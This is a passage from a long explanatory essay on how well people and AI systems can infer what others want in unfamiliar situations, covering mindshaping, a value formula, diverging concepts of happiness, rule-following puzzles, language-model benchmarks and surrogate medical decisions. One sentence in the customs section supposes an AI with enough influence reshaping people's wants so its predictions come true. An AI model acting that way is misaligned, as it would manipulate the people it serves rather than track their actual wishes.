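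In the last of the experiments by Eyal and colleagues, conversation improved accuracy only on the statements people had asked about. One member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements. Those who used whatever method they liked got 4.9 exactly right on average, and those who first imagined a day in their partner's life got about four. Those who spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.6. Others asked about only half the statements, and they improved only on that half. The researchers had chosen largely unrelated statements, so an answer to one gave little information about the rest. People in every group thought they had got between 12 and 15 right, so they had little sense of how much the conversation had helped.

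If correction produces most of the agreement, then agreement should weaken wherever people can't check. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that even on that discussion site, people often start to repair a misunderstanding and don't finish. The problem is worse in very unfamiliar situations because there may be nobody who knows the answer. Kate can tell Harry that she wanted the cake, but she can't tell him how she would feel about food after an operation on her brain. If he asks her afterwards, her answer will reflect her new tastes.

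Correction can also change what people want. The philosopher Matteo Mameli coined the word "mindshaping" in 2001 for cases in which people's expectations about someone's mind help shape that mind to match. For example, adults who expect girls to have certain feelings may keep them away from toys "for boys". The girls then have different experiences and may come to behave as the adults expected. In his 2013 book *Mindshaping*, the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that people understand one another well because imitation, teaching, shared stories and enforced norms have made them alike. He says humans made their behaviour more predictable mainly "by making targets of interpretation easier to interpret" (quoted in Huebner's review of *Mindshaping*, 2013), rather than by developing a more powerful theory of mind.

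Zawidzki's account would explain why observers agree more about simple goals than about priorities. Someone walking towards a food truck probably wants food, and an observer only has to assume she is taking an efficient route. Abstract wants, such as those that go with a belief in democracy, have much looser links to behaviour, and observers can read them reliably only where society has tightened those links. Huebner thinks the core idea is probably true, but finds Zawidzki's arguments hard to evaluate as claims about causes. He suspects that simpler learning from rewards and punishments, which other animals share, played a larger part than Zawidzki allows.

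Apperly (2025) gives observers a more active part in producing the agreement. He describes mindreading as a form of coordination, in which people learn to reach interpretations that others would find plausible and can then do so alone. If he is right, Harry and Joan agree about Kate partly because they have both learned what people say about someone who takes a salad, so their judgments are not fully independent.

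New surroundings alone may not disrupt any of this. Zawidzki points out in *Mind Games* (George Washington University) that people follow social norms even in unfamiliar settings and among strangers. But a foreign railway station still has queues and tickets, while no custom yet covers the offer of a new brain. Nobody has taught Kate what to want in that situation, or Harry how to interpret her. Customs might develop in time, and observers would then probably agree again. However, their agreement would partly reflect what people had since learned to want, and an AI with enough influence over the new customs could make its guesses about people come true.

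### Reasoning from wants that people share

The causes of agreement considered so far depend on the new situation resembling familiar ones, on a chance to ask people what they want, or on customs. Reasoning from what people are already known to want depends less on any of these, so it offers the best hope that agreement will extend to very unfamiliar situations.

de Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting wants that people have never shown the value generalisation problem. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. Statistics can help where there are precedents. Spotify can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band by comparing their listening with other people's. But no such data exist for a technology that nobody has used or a catastrophe that has never happened. The problem also grows with the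 AI's abilities. A system that only chooses songs needs to know about taste in music, while one that could transform society needs to know what people would think of almost anything.

People seem to solve this problem easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. A scorpion would threaten his health, and he presumably wants to stay healthy. The same reasoning applies to unprecedented catastrophes. We know people would not want one because it would destroy so much that they care about.

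The scorpion example alone doesn't prove that people reason in this way, because simulation gives the same answer when people imagine a scorpion on their own pillow and shudder. The two methods differ when the target is unlike the observer. If we learn that the cousin breeds scorpions and keeps them in glass tanks, we can revise our answer without sharing his enthusiasm. Someone who knows only that a chess program aims at checkmate can infer that it will usually protect its queen, without imagining being one.

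### The value of a vaccination

de Font-Reaulx expresses the reasoning in a formula:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

$V(o)$ is the total value of an outcome $o$ to a person, and $r(o)$ is how much she values it for its own sake. The $x_i$ are the other outcomes that $o$ makes more or less likely. The impact of $o$ on one of them is the expected value if $o$ happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't:

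$$\begin{aligned}\text{Impact}(o,x) = {} & [V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)] \\ & - [V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)]\end{aligned}$$

Here $\neg$ means "not", and the probabilities $P$ are the person's own beliefs. Since $x$ either happens or doesn't, the expression simplifies to

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = [P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)] \times [V(x) - V(\neg x)]$$

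In words, the impact is the change in the probability of $x$ multiplied by how much $x$ matters.

His example is Miriam, who is deciding whether to get a flu vaccine. She doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, so $r(o) = 0$. She values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine would reduce her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact is $(0.04 - 0.10) \times (-100) = 6$. She also expects a 50% chance of a sore arm, which she values at −2, so this adds $0.5 \times (-2) = -1$. Vaccination is therefore worth $0 + 6 - 1 = 5$ to her, and she should want it. If she were already immune, the vaccine would not change her risk of flu, and only the −1 for the sore arm would remain.

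Observers can disagree about the numbers and still reach the same conclusion. If Harry puts Miriam's dislike of flu at −100 and Joan puts it at only −30, Joan still values the vaccination at $1.8 - 1 = 0.8$, and both conclude that Miriam wants it. Joan would change her mind only if she put the dislike at less than about 17 points.

An observer can also reason in the other direction. If Harry sees Miriam get vaccinated, he can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and then that she would probably like a colleague with flu to stay at home. De Font-Reaulx criticises standard methods for learning from behaviour because they leave out this step. They might model Miriam as finding vaccination rewarding in itself, which would explain her visit to the clinic but give no reason to expect that she cares about flu.

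The probabilities have to describe causes. Suppose Miriam believes that frail people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu. Vaccination would then be a sign of flu, even though it prevents flu. So de Font-Reaulx has the person imagine intervening to bring $o$ about without changing its causes.

The method is incomplete when something new might be valuable for its own sake. Suppose someone offers Kate a sense that no human has had, such as a bat's echolocation. We can estimate from her known wants whether it would be useful to her, but we can't use the formula to work out whether she would enjoy it. Her enjoyment belongs in $r(o)$, which has to come from somewhere else. De Font-Reaulx rejects the common claim that human values are irreducibly complex, and he is right that many wants serve other wants. But people care about fast cars, freedom of speech and the survival of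 the tiger, which are three of his examples. If they value many such things for their own sake, a learner still has to discover each one separately.

### When a concept no longer clearly applies

Suppose someone offers to scan Kate's brain and run a copy of it on a computer, in a process that destroys the original brain. Harry and Joan agree about everything Kate basically wants. She values surviving in her present life at 100, an uploaded life at 120 and death at 0. They disagree only about whether the upload would still be Kate. Harry gives this a probability of 0.95, and Joan gives it 0.5.

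$$\text{Harry: } 0.95 \times 120 = 114 \qquad \text{Joan: } 0.5 \times 120 = 60$$

Staying as she is would be worth 100 to Kate, so Harry concludes that she would want to upload and Joan concludes that she would not. The answer changes at a probability of $100/120$, or about 0.83. Harry and Joan have attributed the same basic wants to Kate, with the same strengths, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

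A clinical trial could have settled a disagreement between Harry and Joan about how well the flu vaccine works. It is hard to see what trial could settle whether the upload is Kate, because it will say it is Kate and remember the canteen either way. Harry and Joan could know every physical detail of the procedure and still disagree. Uploading separates a person's body, memories and character. In ordinary life these stay together, so people can want to survive without deciding which of them their survival depends on.

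One reply is that Harry and Joan have used the wrong numbers. The probabilities in de Font-Reaulx's formula are the target's own, so Harry and Joan should use Kate's view of uploading instead of theirs. If she has thought about it and settled on a probability of 0.95, both should put the value to her at 114, even if Joan thinks Kate would die.

This reply works if Kate has a settled view, but many people have never thought about the question. An observer who fills the gap with her own view is projecting a belief about personal identity, which is no safer than projecting a taste for salad. If Kate does have a view and Joan thinks it is mistaken, Joan faces a question that de Font-Reaulx leaves open: whether an AI should help someone to smoke if he smokes only because he falsely believes that it is harmless. Kate's case is harder, because doctors can show that the smoker is wrong, but nobody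 knows how to show that Kate is.

### Disasters and good futures

The method looks more dependable for ruling out disasters than for ranking good futures, and the formula shows why. Suppose Kate wants good health and close friendships. Harry thinks health matters more to her, so he gives health a weight of 60 and friendship 40. Joan thinks friendship matters more and reverses the weights. Three possible futures would change Kate's chances of having good health and close friendships.

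| Future | Change in chance of health | Change in chance of friendship | Value according to Harry | Value according to Joan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical progress | +0.4 | +0.1 | 28 | 22 |
| Closer communities | +0.1 | +0.4 | 22 | 28 |
| Social collapse | −0.6 | −0.7 | −64 | −66 |

Harry and Joan rank the two good futures in opposite orders but almost exactly agree about the collapse. This agreement doesn't depend on their particular weights, because a future that makes everything a person wants less likely has a negative impact whatever positive weights an observer gives those wants. Good futures usually offer more of one thing and less of another, so their ranking depends on how strongly the person wants each thing, and people agree less about that.

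This supports the more careful part of de Font-Reaulx's argument, that a normal human attitude to large catastrophes should be easy to infer. An AI that reliably avoided every outcome that plainly damages all of a person's basic wants would already be much safer than one that didn't. Observers with quite different views of Kate could agree on which outcomes those are.

However, they also have to recognise a disaster. If someone proposed uploading the whole of humanity, Harry would expect a modest improvement, while Joan would see an even chance that everyone dies, so they would disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. Observers can also overlook the same want. The table has no column for freedom, so Harry and Joan would both give a high score to a future in which people were healthy and had many friends but could make no decisions of their own, and their agreement would be weak evidence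 that people would want it.

### Do language models find the deeper want?

To reason from one want to another, an observer first has to identify the want behind a choice. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this. In its example, someone always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and these doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. A good assistant would recommend other doctors who explain things well, while a poor one would recommend more specialists in family medicine.

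The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. In one case, a user always prefers an AI tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over one that corrects past errors and behaves the same way with everyone. Avoiding harm and correcting errors are the deeper values, and adaptability is a surface feature. The researchers show a model 5, 20 or 40 such choices, then swap the surface features, so that the user must choose between a tool that avoids harm but doesn't adapt and one that corrects errors and does adapt. The model predicts which the user will prefer.

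In 104,725 trials, nine models followed the deeper value only 30% of the time, and every model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Seeing more examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, the rate fell to 25%, apparently because the models focused on the surface features. Explicitly telling them to go by the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%.

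The value and the surface feature always occurred together in the examples, so the choices fitted both readings. The user may really have cared most about adaptability, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that matches the value. But this ambiguity can't explain the low rate among models explicitly told to follow the value. The models did much better when the researchers told them which values the options expressed, so their main difficulty seems to have been finding the value rather than applying it.

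People also did well when they knew the value. In 91% of 200 trials, they predicted that the user would choose the option that matched it. But people didn't take the main test, so we don't know whether they would have beaten the models at it.

The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. But newer models have also had trouble with a related task. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tested whether several of them, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, followed a user's stated preferences. They did worse when they had to extend a preference to a situation the user hadn't mentioned. Reminding them to consider the user's preferences helped, and some then did better on the new situations than they had on the original ones without the reminder. So part of the problem was that the models didn't make inferences they were able to make.

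How well the inference works also depends on which known preference it starts from. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) measured attitudes to risk in 547 people and 54 language models. The models' answers to survey questions about risk predicted how boldly they responded to dilemmas written by people, but their choices between lotteries did not. The pattern in humans was similar. Harry could know exactly which gambles Kate would accept and still have little idea whether she would risk an operation on her brain, even though lotteries have precise stakes and odds.

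## How can people who agree on ordinary cases disagree on extreme ones?

Harry and Joan often work out what Kate wants by asking which option would make her happier. They may mean different things by "happier", and they could know her for years without discovering the difference. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explained how this could happen in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018).

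### Learning a word from easy examples

Alexander imagines a girl who sees a millionaire with a loving family, and her father tells her the man must be very happy. Then she sees a prisoner in chronic pain, and her mother tells her he must be very sad. After enough examples like these, she can use the word "happy" as well as anyone. But the millionaire both feels better than the prisoner and thinks better of his life, so she can't tell from the examples whether being happy means feeling good or thinking well of one's life.

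Surveys rank countries differently depending on how they measure happiness. Alexander cites research in which Scandinavian countries come top when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people say how meaningful their lives are. A girl who learned the word "happy" from her parents will have an opinion about whether Finns or Costa Ricans are happier, although nothing her parents told her settles the matter. Alexander suspects that chance differences in how people learn the word incline them towards one answer. Two people who disagree about Finland and Costa Rica would still both immediately say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. They might agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never realise that they had different concepts of it.

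Alexander admits that he doesn't know how children really learn words. But there is evidence that people hold different concepts without noticing. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half the participants judged animals and half judged politicians. People gave the same answer 88% of the time when a question was repeated, so they weren't guessing. But their answers fell into distinct clusters, and the researchers estimated that people hold at least ten to thirty different concepts for even a common noun. Participants usually guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with each answer, even for answers that almost nobody else gave.

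Evidence about how people think of finches may not apply to what people want, and two people who judge the similarity between finches and whales differently will still point to the same birds. However, to apply a word to something new, people have to judge what it resembles. Marti and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people disagreed more about unusual examples, such as vessels shaped somewhere between a cup and a bowl, than about typical ones.

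### How often would Harry and Joan agree?

Suppose Harry judges what Kate wants by how much pleasure he expects each option to give her, while Joan judges it by how much she expects Kate to approve of her own life as a result. Across ordinary options, such as jobs, flats and holidays, each set of scores follows a bell curve, and the two sets have a correlation of 0.95. From this, we can calculate how often Harry and Joan would rank two randomly chosen options in the same order.

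The method starts from a picture in Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2015), the essay that inspired Alexander's. Harry's scale and Joan's scale are two arrows from the same point, and the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them is the correlation $\rho$. A correlation of 0.95 gives an angle of about 18 degrees. The options are dots in a round cloud, and each observer scores a dot by how far it lies along that observer's arrow.

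Now pick two dots at random and draw a line from the first to the second. The line is equally likely to point in any direction. Harry prefers the second option if the line points less than 90 degrees away from his arrow, and Joan prefers it if the line points less than 90 degrees away from hers. They disagree only if the line goes forwards on one scale and backwards on the other. The directions in which this happens form two wedges, each $\theta$ wide, out of a full circle of 360 degrees. So

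$$P(\text{agree}) = 1 - \frac{2\theta}{360^\circ} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

where the arcsine is in radians. For a correlation of 0.95, this gives $0.5 + 1.253/3.142 \approx 0.90$. Harry and Joan would agree about 90% of the time, although neither gives any weight to what the other thinks matters.

They would also have little reason to suspect this, because they would mostly disagree about close calls. If Harry thinks one option is better by a standard deviation, which is a typical distance from the average, Joan agrees about 98% of the time. If he thinks it is better by only a tenth of that, she agrees about 59% of the time. Harry would probably blame carelessness for these disagreements.

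The same formula shows what happens if pleasure and approval no longer occur together. The last column of the table describes milder versions of Harry and Joan, who each care about both. Harry gives pleasure a weight of 70 and approval a weight of 30, and Joan does the reverse.

| Correlation between pleasure and approval | Agreement if Harry counts only pleasure and Joan only approval | Agreement if both count both |
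|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 96% |
| 0 | 50% | 76% |
| −0.9 | 14% | 33% |

At a correlation of −0.9, we could predict Joan's answer quite well by reversing Harry's. Neither of them has changed their mind about anything. The milder observers do better, but they still disagree about two pairs in three. (The model leaves out other differences, such as how willing each observer thinks Kate is to take risks.)

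The figure of 0.95 is only an assumption, and Guzey thinks even its sign is wrong. In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, Guzey argues that the most meaningful lives involve constant struggle against adversity, so people have to give up positive emotion to get more meaning, and not only at the extremes. This can't be true of every comparison, because the prisoner in chronic pain may well have less of both than the millionaire. But it could be true of many choices between comfortable lives, such as between an easy job and a demanding one. If so, Harry and Joan would disagree about some fairly ordinary choices.

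### Further out, or somewhere different

Alexander took the phrase "tails coming apart" from Lewis, who used it for a much milder problem. The tails are the extreme ends of a distribution. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but many thousands of American men who are taller than the average professional player don't play professionally. Lewis explains that other traits, such as agility, also matter, and that someone who is exceptional in one trait is usually less exceptional in the others.

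This kind of divergence does little harm. If Harry expects an option to give Kate four standard deviations more pleasure than average, Joan's expected score for it is $0.95 \times 4 = 3.8$ standard deviations above average. They would agree less often about how to rank the very best options, only about seven times in ten for two options in Harry's top 1%. But Joan would still think nearly all of those options were excellent, so Kate would lose little if Harry chose for her.

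The problem is more serious if the pattern itself changes. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a disorder of the pituitary gland, and he needed leg braces to walk. Someone who had learned from ordinary players that height helps in basketball would have been badly wrong to expect him to play well.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises for the measure, which is why it matters for powerful AI systems. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes different versions of this problem. In the mild version, the measure contains noise, and selecting for high scores also selects for noise. In another version, called a change in regime, the relationship between the measure and the goal differs from one region to another. For example, wind speed depends on height in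 one way near the ground and in another above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so even perfect knowledge of the lower layer would not be enough to predict what happens in the upper one.

They also describe a case in which the relationship is the same everywhere but people have seen too little of it. Suppose Kate's approval of her life depends on her pleasure $p$ as follows:

$$\text{approval} = p - 0.02\,p^2$$

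If ordinary options give her between 0 and 10 units of pleasure, the second term is small, and approval rises almost in a straight line. Approval peaks at 25 units of pleasure and then falls. Harry and Joan would agree about every pair of options below 25 and disagree about every pair above it. Their record on ordinary options would show perfect agreement and only a faint sign of the reversal.

Alexander himself doubted that "tails" was the right metaphor, because people with an exceptional grip still have fairly strong arms. He suggested a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains instead. The Red Line and the Green Line stop at the same stations between Balboa Park and West Oakland, then separate and end on opposite sides of the map. He drew the comparison to explain disagreements about morality, but it also applies to Harry and Joan. A long record of agreement can be misleading because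 all of it may come from cases like the shared stretch of track, where different views lead to the same answer.

### Goodman's emeralds and Kripke's sums

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is a more general version of this problem. Goodman asked why people who have seen many green emeralds expect the next one to be green. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is either green and observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before that date. Every emerald observed before the date is both green and grue, so these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But if all emeralds are grue, those first seen after the date will be blue.

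Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about meaning in a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it, someone who has never dealt with numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic tells her the answer should be 5, because she has always meant "quus" by "plus". Quus gives the usual sum for numbers below 57 and 5 for anything else, so it fits all her past sums. She can't refute the sceptic by citing the rule she learned, because the sceptic can reinterpret the rule's words in the same way.

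The puzzle applies to wants as well as words. If someone wants a particular brand of cigar, only smoking that brand satisfies the want. The sceptic can ask what in the person's mind determines which things would satisfy the want. Kate's wish to survive, which seemed clear until someone offered to upload her, raises the same question.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, Kate's behaviour doesn't determine what she wants. Goodman's and Kripke's puzzles imply that even a complete record of agreed judgments about her wants wouldn't determine the next one. An AI could learn every judgment that Harry and Joan have ever shared about what Kate wants, and those judgments would still fit both "whatever gives her most pleasure" and "whatever makes her approve most of her life".

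### Some ways of going on are natural

Kripke called the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", and in practice nobody answers 5. One explanation is that people share a sense of which things are alike. The philosopher W. V. Quine wrote that this sense presumably evolved because it helped our ancestors predict things (quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). If Harry and Joan inherited the same sense of similarity, they should apply many words to new cases in the same way without discussing it.

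Other philosophers have tried to use natural similarity to answer Kripke directly. David Lewis argued that adding large numbers is a way of carrying on as before, while "quadding" them is doing something different, so addition is the better candidate for what people mean. Paul Boghossian objected that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. James Shaw's more recent version of the answer relies only on the everyday idea of a regular and uniform continuation.

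Even if one of these replies succeeds, it helps Harry and Joan less than it helps someone doing sums. Quus is an absurd rule that no one would follow, but pleasure and approval are both natural things to care about, so neither Harry nor Joan is being strange by continuing as before. Quine also thought that people's sense of similarity changes and "turns multiple" as they mature, so adults with different experience may find different continuations natural. And natural selection could only favour a sense of similarity for situations that affected our ancestors' survival, which did not include operations to change what someone enjoys.

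Kripke's own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, relies on the community. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, people may say that a speaker means green by "green" if they see that she uses the word as they do in enough cases. By that standard, Harry and Joan both understand the word "want". But the standard does not settle a new case that divides the whole community.

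Another reply is that a person's meaning depends on what he is disposed to say, including about cases he hasn't met. Harry would presumably give some answer about the brain operation if asked. This might show that his concept is definite, but not that it matches Joan's. The reply also has difficulty with options too complicated for any human to understand. Simon Blackburn compared people's dispositions to the fragility of a glass, which would break on a distant star even though nobody can take it there. Boghossian answered that the glass could be on that star without changing, whereas a person would need an impossibly large brain to add some numbers. Likewise, what Harry would say about a very complicated future if he had a much larger mind may be little evidence of what he means now.

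### Causes that persist

The best reason to expect agreement to extend to new situations is that the same things, such as good health, close friends and satisfying work, tend to produce both pleasure and approval. A completely new option can still affect Kate through these causes. Nobody has lived on Mars, but Harry and Joan can both predict that she would not want to be ill and lonely there, whichever of them is right about what matters most to her.

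An implant that stimulated pleasure directly would bypass those causes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' test scores to raise them, so that the scores no longer show how much the students have learned. Similarly, the pleasure from an implant would no longer show that Kate's life was going well by her own standards. Harry and Joan could disagree more about a small device in Kate's brain than about a journey to another planet, so the strangeness of an option is a poor guide to whether observers will agree about it.

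Agreement could also fall if life became very good. Suppose the shared causes account for 95% of the variation in pleasure and in approval, and the remaining 5% of each is independent, which gives the correlation of 0.95. If a future society gave everyone perfect health, friendships and work, only the independent parts would still vary. The correlation would drop to zero, and Harry and Joan would agree about half the time. They would disagree over fairly small differences between excellent lives, unless new technology made those differences large.

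Harry and Joan would also agree about a new kind of option if it worked through causes that still link pleasure to approval. Where that link breaks, they would agree only if they weighed pleasure and approval in nearly the same way, or if the option were clearly better or clearly worse in both respects, as a catastrophe usually is.

For them to be accurate as well, Kate would have to extend her own idea of a good life in the same direction, and she may not have a settled direction. Alexander wrote that in his own moral intuitions he tries to follow every train line at once, so when the lines separate, each destination seems repugnant to him. If Kate wants a life that is pleasant and that she approves of, and has never had to choose between the two, the implant may leave her as divided as Harry and Joan are.

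## How well do people judge wants in conditions of life they have never known?

Nobody has lived for years with the pleasure implant that divided Harry and Joan, so nobody can tell them who is right. The closest cases researchers have been able to test come from medicine. A healthy man may have to say whether his wife would want a ventilator if she were in a coma, although he has never been in one. Researchers can ask her the same question beforehand, and people with conditions such as kidney failure can describe what their lives are like.

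### What families know

When patients can't make their own decisions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a spouse or close relative. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard that doctors and lawyers call substituted judgment. Researchers test surrogates by asking a patient what treatment she would want in hypothetical scenarios and separately asking the surrogate to predict her answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and after a few months recovery looks unlikely. The surrogate has to predict whether she would want doctors to try to restart her heart if it stopped.

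*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences. The studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and the surrogates were right in 68% of 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and surrogates who had discussed treatment preferences with the patient were no more accurate either.

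Later studies have found similar accuracy, but their findings are mixed on whether discussion improves it. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% in studies that included dementia scenarios, with a range of 33% to 100%. In one study of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were nearly twice as high if the patient had talked to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. In another, of 2,750 pairs, discussion made surrogates less likely to say they were unsure but no less likely to be wrong. The couples in the experiment by Eyal and colleagues improved only on the statements they had asked about, so a general talk about dying may do little to help a surrogate predict whether the patient would want a feeding tube.

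Surrogates also seem to know what matters to a patient better than they know how much it matters. In a study of 267 pairs that Clayton and colleagues describe, surrogates could generally tell which values were important to the patient but underestimated the importance of 16 of the 24.

### What is 68% worth?

If 70% of patients refuse a treatment, a stranger who always predicts refusal will be right 70% of the time. So relatives' 68% accuracy in the 2006 review could reflect a lot of knowledge about individual patients or almost none. *Life-Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that 69% of 5,373 older Americans would reject all life-prolonging treatment if they were severely disabled or in severe pain. The 2006 review used different scenarios, but this finding suggests that a stranger could predict about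 as well as a relative.

In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) surveyed 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over, whose partners answered the same questions. Of these people, 94.6% would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated and unlikely to recover, but only 81.3% correctly predicted their partner's answer. A stranger who always guessed that the person would forgo treatment could have done better, in part because most of those who didn't predict correctly said they had no idea.

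Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this problem:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Chance agreement is how often the two sets of answers would match if we shuffled the surrogates among the patients. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that surrogates do no better than if they had been answering for someone else's relative. A stroke study, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, put four choices to 200 pairs. Its counts give these results:

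| Choice offered to the patient | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 95% | 0.18 |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 86% | 0.07 |
| The drug or a standard randomised trial | 74% | 71% | 0.11 |
| The drug or a trial that adapts as results come in | 49% | 50% | −0.02 |

Kappa can be misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer, as in the first scenario, where only five of the 200 patients refused the drug. The last scenario avoids this problem because patients were fairly evenly divided, and there the surrogates did about as well as chance.

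The surrogates knew very little about the individual patient in any of the four scenarios. Their agreement fell from 96% to 49% mainly because the patients stopped wanting the same thing. If Harry and Joan's agreement about Kate works this way, it will extend only to new situations where most people would still want the same thing.

### Predicting without knowing the patient

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same researchers as the 2006 review, tested a simple rule as a replacement for the surrogate. The rule, based on surveys of the American public, predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. Many scenarios gave no exact odds, so the researchers had to treat a gloomy description as a prediction of refusal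 and a hopeful one as a prediction of acceptance. With that approximation, the rule was right 78.5% of the time in the scenarios to which it applied, about as often as the patients' own families, who were right 78.4% of the time.

Machine learning has improved on this only modestly. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, more often than people's partners were. But 63% of the people in the sample that Meier and colleagues drew from the same survey wanted resuscitation, so always predicting "yes" for that sample would have been right about 63% of the time.

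A more ambitious proposal is to train a language model on one patient's own writing and records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend this idea in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, though they had not yet finished a detailed prototype. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the patient's writing reveals what she wanted, doctors can read it themselves, and if it doesn't, the model will produce a plausible answer based on what other people want. If this were always true, it would be a bad sign for far cases, where there are no other people to learn from. But a patient's writing can also give indirect evidence. A patient who never mentioned feeding tubes may have written a great deal about her independence, and the model could help if it can infer from this whether she would want one.

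### Does an unfamiliar condition make it harder?

Surrogates were 78% accurate in the scenarios Shalowitz and colleagues used to test their rule, compared with 68% across the whole review. The researchers suggested that these scenarios were easier because they involved the patient's current health, or conditions and treatments familiar to the public, such as coma and resuscitation. If so, surrogates are less accurate when conditions are less familiar.

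Some of the dementia studies fit this explanation. In one with 60 pairs, surrogates were right 51% of the time about what the patient would want in their current health and 36% of the time for a severe stroke with coma. But they did worst on cancer, at 30%, though most families know more about cancer than about comas. Another study found 87% accuracy for a scenario about cognitive impairment and 74% for one about pain, which everyone has felt. Among the Swiss couples, 42% misjudged whether their partner cared about choosing where to die, while only 8% misjudged their partner's view of treatment without hope of recovery.

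*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites an earlier review which found that surrogates were more accurate in more extreme scenarios. This makes sense if most patients want the same thing in extreme scenarios, just as Harry and Joan could agree about social collapse while ranking two good futures differently. How well people judge what others want may therefore depend more on how bad a condition is than on how strange it is.

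A small experiment tested more directly whether seeing the condition helps. Surrogates in 14 pairs either heard a description of advanced dementia or also watched a video of a patient with it. All who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with a third of the others. With so few pairs, this is only weak evidence, and a vivid video might raise agreement by pushing everyone towards the same answer.

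Experience may even make surrogates worse at predicting what patients want. In the study of 300 pairs, surrogates with experience of life-sustaining treatment had less than half the odds of predicting correctly than those without it. One possible reason is that experience changes what surrogates want for themselves. Bloom and Siedlecki (2025), in *Personal End-of-Life Healthcare Preferences Among Bereaved Surrogates to People With Dementia*, gave 992 people four scenarios about their own care. In three of them, people who had been surrogates for someone who died were less likely than others to choose the most aggressive treatment. If they assumed that a patient who had never seen such treatment wanted the same, they would often be wrong about what she would say. Neither study tested this explanation.

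### The surrogate's own wishes

Two more studies point to projection. Clayton and colleagues describe a study of 235 patient-surrogate pairs in which surrogates were less accurate when they and the patient rated the quality of life in a condition differently, for all three conditions tested. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports a study in which surrogates' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence what they recommended for patients.

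However, surrogates don't always choose what they think the patient wants. According to research described in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, people predict that others would take about the same risks as they would themselves, which looks like projection, but they take fewer risks when deciding for someone else than when deciding for themselves. A daughter might believe that her father would refuse an operation and still agree to it because she doesn't want to be responsible for his death. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* likewise concludes that some apparent errors reflect the surrogate's attitude to risk rather than a mistake about what the partner wants.

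Some surrogates don't try to follow the patient's wants. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of 26 experienced surrogates said they wouldn't use a statistical predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. An AI that learned from surrogates' decisions would need to distinguish decisions based on the patient's wants from those based on the patient's best interests.

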